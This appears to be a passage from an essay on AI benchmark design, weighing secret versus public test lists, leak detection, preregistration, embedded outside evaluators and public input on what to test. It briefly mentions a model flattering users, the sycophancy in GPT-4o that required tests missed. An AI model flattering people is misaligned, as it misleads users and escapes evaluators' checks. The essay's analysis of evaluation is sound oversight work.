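A score based on one task depends heavily on luck. The evaluator can reduce the noise by drawing more tasks in each round, but if it publishes them afterwards, the developer learns faster what the evaluator tends to test.

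Truong and colleagues model the developer as gradually replacing its first expectations with its observations. After observing *m* of the *N* relevant tasks, it gives its observations a weight of *m*/(*m* + *N*). If its first expectations matched the true relevances, the shortfall is at most 4*B* times this weight. The table assumes 400 relevant tasks, of which the evaluator knows 90, and a standard deviation of 0.3 in a model's scores on those 90.

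| Tasks drawn per round | Typical error in one round's score | Weight of observations after 25 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.15 | 20% |
| 32 | 0.04 | 67% |

An error of 0.30 would make a leaderboard almost useless for telling good models apart. Drawing 32 tasks gives a usable score, but within 25 rounds the developer relies mostly on what it has seen.

The evaluator can counter this by continually adding subjects it had missed. Truong and colleagues suggest finding them through user reports of failures, coverage audits, and checks on whether rankings change with the choice of tasks. In their simulation, based on MMLU-Pro results, the evaluator knew tasks for only four of eight skills. The harm from leaks kept growing if the evaluator added no new subjects, but rose at first and then fell if it did.

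They also derive the number of tasks per round, *k*, that minimises the combined cost of noise and leaks:

$$L(k)=\frac{\sigma^2}{k}+\frac{k}{\rho N+k}$$

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the scores and *ρ* is the share of the test mix that the evaluator corrects in each round. With the figures above and *ρ* at 0.1, the best choice is two tasks, which would leave a typical error of about 0.21. Few people who rely on a leaderboard would accept an error that large. The formula adds a squared error and an unsquared loss with equal weight, so an evaluator who needs precise rankings should give the error more weight.

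### Does secrecy work outside the model?

Keeping the list secret gives the developer no reason to train more broadly if it thinks the evaluator is ignorant or predictable. Secrecy works best when the developer knows about many dangers and assumes the evaluator does too, which is more plausible for a large AI company than for a small one.

The developer in the game also cares only about its score. A real developer has customers who will complain if its model gives bad advice, so it has some reason to improve abilities that nobody tests. This makes public benchmarks less harmful than the theorem might suggest. But customers are slow to notice some faults and may even enjoy others, such as flattery.

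A more serious problem is that the evaluator in the game acts in society's interest. Even a well-meaning evaluator forgets criteria, and secrecy prevents outsiders from pointing out the missing ones. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that private benchmarks can make evaluators less accountable.

In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, a preprint from an overlapping team, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with six developers, 13 benchmarks, 51 groups of users, investors and a regulator. Language models played the developers' strategy teams, the investors and the regulator over 40 rounds. The researchers measured the gap between a benchmark's score and how satisfied users with matching needs would be.

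Making every benchmark private reduced this gap on ten of the 13 benchmarks but widened it on three, which tested clinical reasoning, legal reasoning and instruction following. The researchers had assumed that a private test weights abilities somewhat differently from the public version. Suppose a model scores 0.5 on medical knowledge and 0.7 on reasoning. It would score 0.57 on a public clinical test that is 65% knowledge and 35% reasoning, but 0.61 on a private version that is 45% knowledge and 55% reasoning, although it would be no more useful to doctors.

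When Dave and colleagues kept the private weights identical to the public ones, the consistent pattern disappeared. An evaluator who hides questions should therefore check that those questions still test the mix of abilities described publicly.

The simulation provides little evidence about whether secrecy makes developers train more broadly. In the version where fixed rules replaced the language models, the change in scoring weights accounted for 93% to 96% of the effect, and training hardly mattered. But the developers in that version couldn't see which benchmarks were private, so they couldn't respond to the secrecy. The researchers also chose the users' needs themselves, and counting only the groups most concerned about safety reversed the result on four of the 13 benchmarks. They present their findings as hypotheses to test on real leaderboards.

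### Compromises between openness and secrecy

An evaluator can publish its test categories, their weights and the reasons for them, but keep the questions private, as MLCommons mostly does with AILuminate. Outsiders can then notice a missing subject, and models can't memorise the answers, but developers still know which subjects they can neglect.

Whether it matters that developers prepare for a test depends on the test's purpose. A regulator that wants every medical chatbot to tell people who report an overdose to contact the emergency services should publish that requirement so that developers train for it. But an evaluator who wants to call a model "safe" in general needs evidence about subjects that the developer didn't prepare for.

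That evaluator could announce most of the categories and reserve part of the score for subjects it will name only after testing. If the reserve is too small, though, it may not change the developer's choice. In the earlier example, suppose the reserve is 30% of the score. The developer expects half of the reserve to be about safe advice, and thinks both plans would do equally well on the other half. Compared with the narrow plan, the broad plan gains 0.5 on 15% of the score, or 0.075, and loses 0.1 on the announced 70%, or 0.07, so it is slightly better for the developer. With a reserve of 20%, the broad plan would gain 0.05 and lose 0.08, so the developer would stay with the narrow plan.

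Evaluators can also register their scope before they see any results, as medical researchers register clinical trials. The record would include the tests, the weight given to each, the reasons for these choices and the date. Readers could then see if a developer registered 20 tests but reported only eight. If the plan has to stay secret, the evaluator can publish a cryptographic fingerprint, which is a short code calculated from the plan. When the evaluator releases the plan, anyone can recalculate the code and check that it matches, because even a small change to the plan would produce a different code.

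The register should allow amendments, since people often discover criteria only while grading. For each amendment, the evaluator should state what changed, why, and whether they had already seen the scores. Reporting results under both the old and new versions would show how much the change mattered. Registration can't reveal tests a developer ran privately beforehand, though, so a developer who tries 27 variants and registers the best one will look as if they had tested only one.

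Rotating the tests helps most when the subjects change as well as the questions. New questions on the same subjects prevent memorisation, but a developer can still work out which subjects never appear. Changing the subjects makes scores harder to compare over time, as with the Artificial Analysis index, so an evaluator could keep a fixed set of tests for comparison and rotate the rest. Rotating tests takes a lot of work. Truong and colleagues note that HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers elsewhere produced hundreds every year.

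Two other proposals address narrower problems. In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) analyse a game in which competing developers can raise their scores by training for the benchmark. They favour tune-before-test, in which the evaluator gives every model the same training for the task before testing it. A developer then gains little from having already done that training. In their game, the resulting ranking reflects the models' underlying quality, but it still covers only the tasks the evaluator chose.

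*CapBencher* (Ishida, Lodkaew and Yamane, 2026) proposes detecting leaks with a test that has a known maximum expected score for any model whose developer hasn't seen the answer key. For instance, each question might have two equally correct answers, of which the key accepts one at random, so such a model would average at most 50%. On 200 of these questions, it would have only about a 0.3% chance of getting 120 or more right by luck, so a score that high would suggest that the developer had seen the key. This method protects the questions, but it can't show that the test leaves out a subject.

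### Outside evaluators inside the companies

An independent reviewer could check a secret test plan without making it public. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment.

An embedded evaluator could detect selective reporting by comparing the tests that a company ran with those it published. To catch problems that the company didn't test for, the evaluator would also need to be able to add a test, get enough access to run it, and tell the public if the company refused. An outsider who only checked whether OpenAI ran its required tests properly in April 2025 would have missed the sycophancy in GPT-4o, because none of those tests measured it.

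Dave and colleagues point out that evaluators may also face a conflict of interest if the companies they evaluate pay them or buy other services from them. They cite minimum conditions that the AI Evaluator Forum proposed in 2025 on access to models, pay that depends on results, and when evaluators should withdraw. An evaluator who hopes for another contract may hesitate to suggest an expensive test, even if nobody asks them to hold back.

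Outsiders who trained in the same field as the developers may also share their blind spots, however independent they are of the company's management.

### Letting the public choose

People outside the field can raise concerns that people within it have not considered. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults, broadly representative in age, gender, income and region, to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The participants submitted more than 1,100 statements, and the resulting principles overlapped by only about half with Anthropic's own. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

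Anthropic then trained a model on the public's principles, but its researchers chose to test it with existing benchmarks, including MMLU and BBQ. A test of how well the model helped a blind user, for example, would have more closely matched what the participants asked for.

Reuel and colleagues interviewed more than 20 people, including policymakers, developers, researchers and people from organisations that use AI models, then revised the BetterBench criteria in response to their feedback and rescored benchmarks where necessary. All the participants were unpaid volunteers with a professional interest in benchmarks, and the groups did not include people AI systems make decisions about.

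The final BetterBench assessment included only criteria on which the researchers and interviewees agreed. This rule makes the scores easier to defend, but it probably excludes concerns that matter greatly to a few people. The researchers listed some debatable considerations separately, such as whether a benchmark should be general or specific.

A small panel can leave out some of the people affected. A group that makes up 1% of the population has a 74% chance of having no members on a randomly chosen panel of 30. Organisers would also learn little about what people in Nigeria need from even a perfectly representative sample of Americans. They can recruit more people from small groups that face serious harm, but someone still has to decide which groups those are.

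A representative group matters less for finding omissions than for setting weights. If one benefits claimant mentions appeals, the council can add them to its list, however unusual that claimant is. But when a panel decides whether appeals should make up 5% or 30% of the score, one with more claimants may choose a higher figure. The council could accept suggestions from anyone and use a more balanced group to set the weights.

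Another objection is that most people don't know enough, but they can help choose what to test without designing the tests. They can say which outcomes they most want to avoid, while specialists estimate how likely each one is and which abilities could lead to it. Specialists are needed because a randomly chosen adult may overestimate dramatic dangers and can't judge whether a laboratory test is a good measure of a model's ability to help make a pathogen. People also have expertise of their own. A claimant whose application was refused may know more about what confuses applicants than the engineer who built the assistant.

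Public participation can conflict with secrecy. If 1,000 people discuss which subjects to test, developers will find out which subjects were chosen. An evaluator could let the public choose the announced categories and ask a smaller group, including people from outside the field, to choose the reserved ones in confidence. If the evaluator then published the reserved categories and the reasons for them after testing, everyone else could object before the next round.
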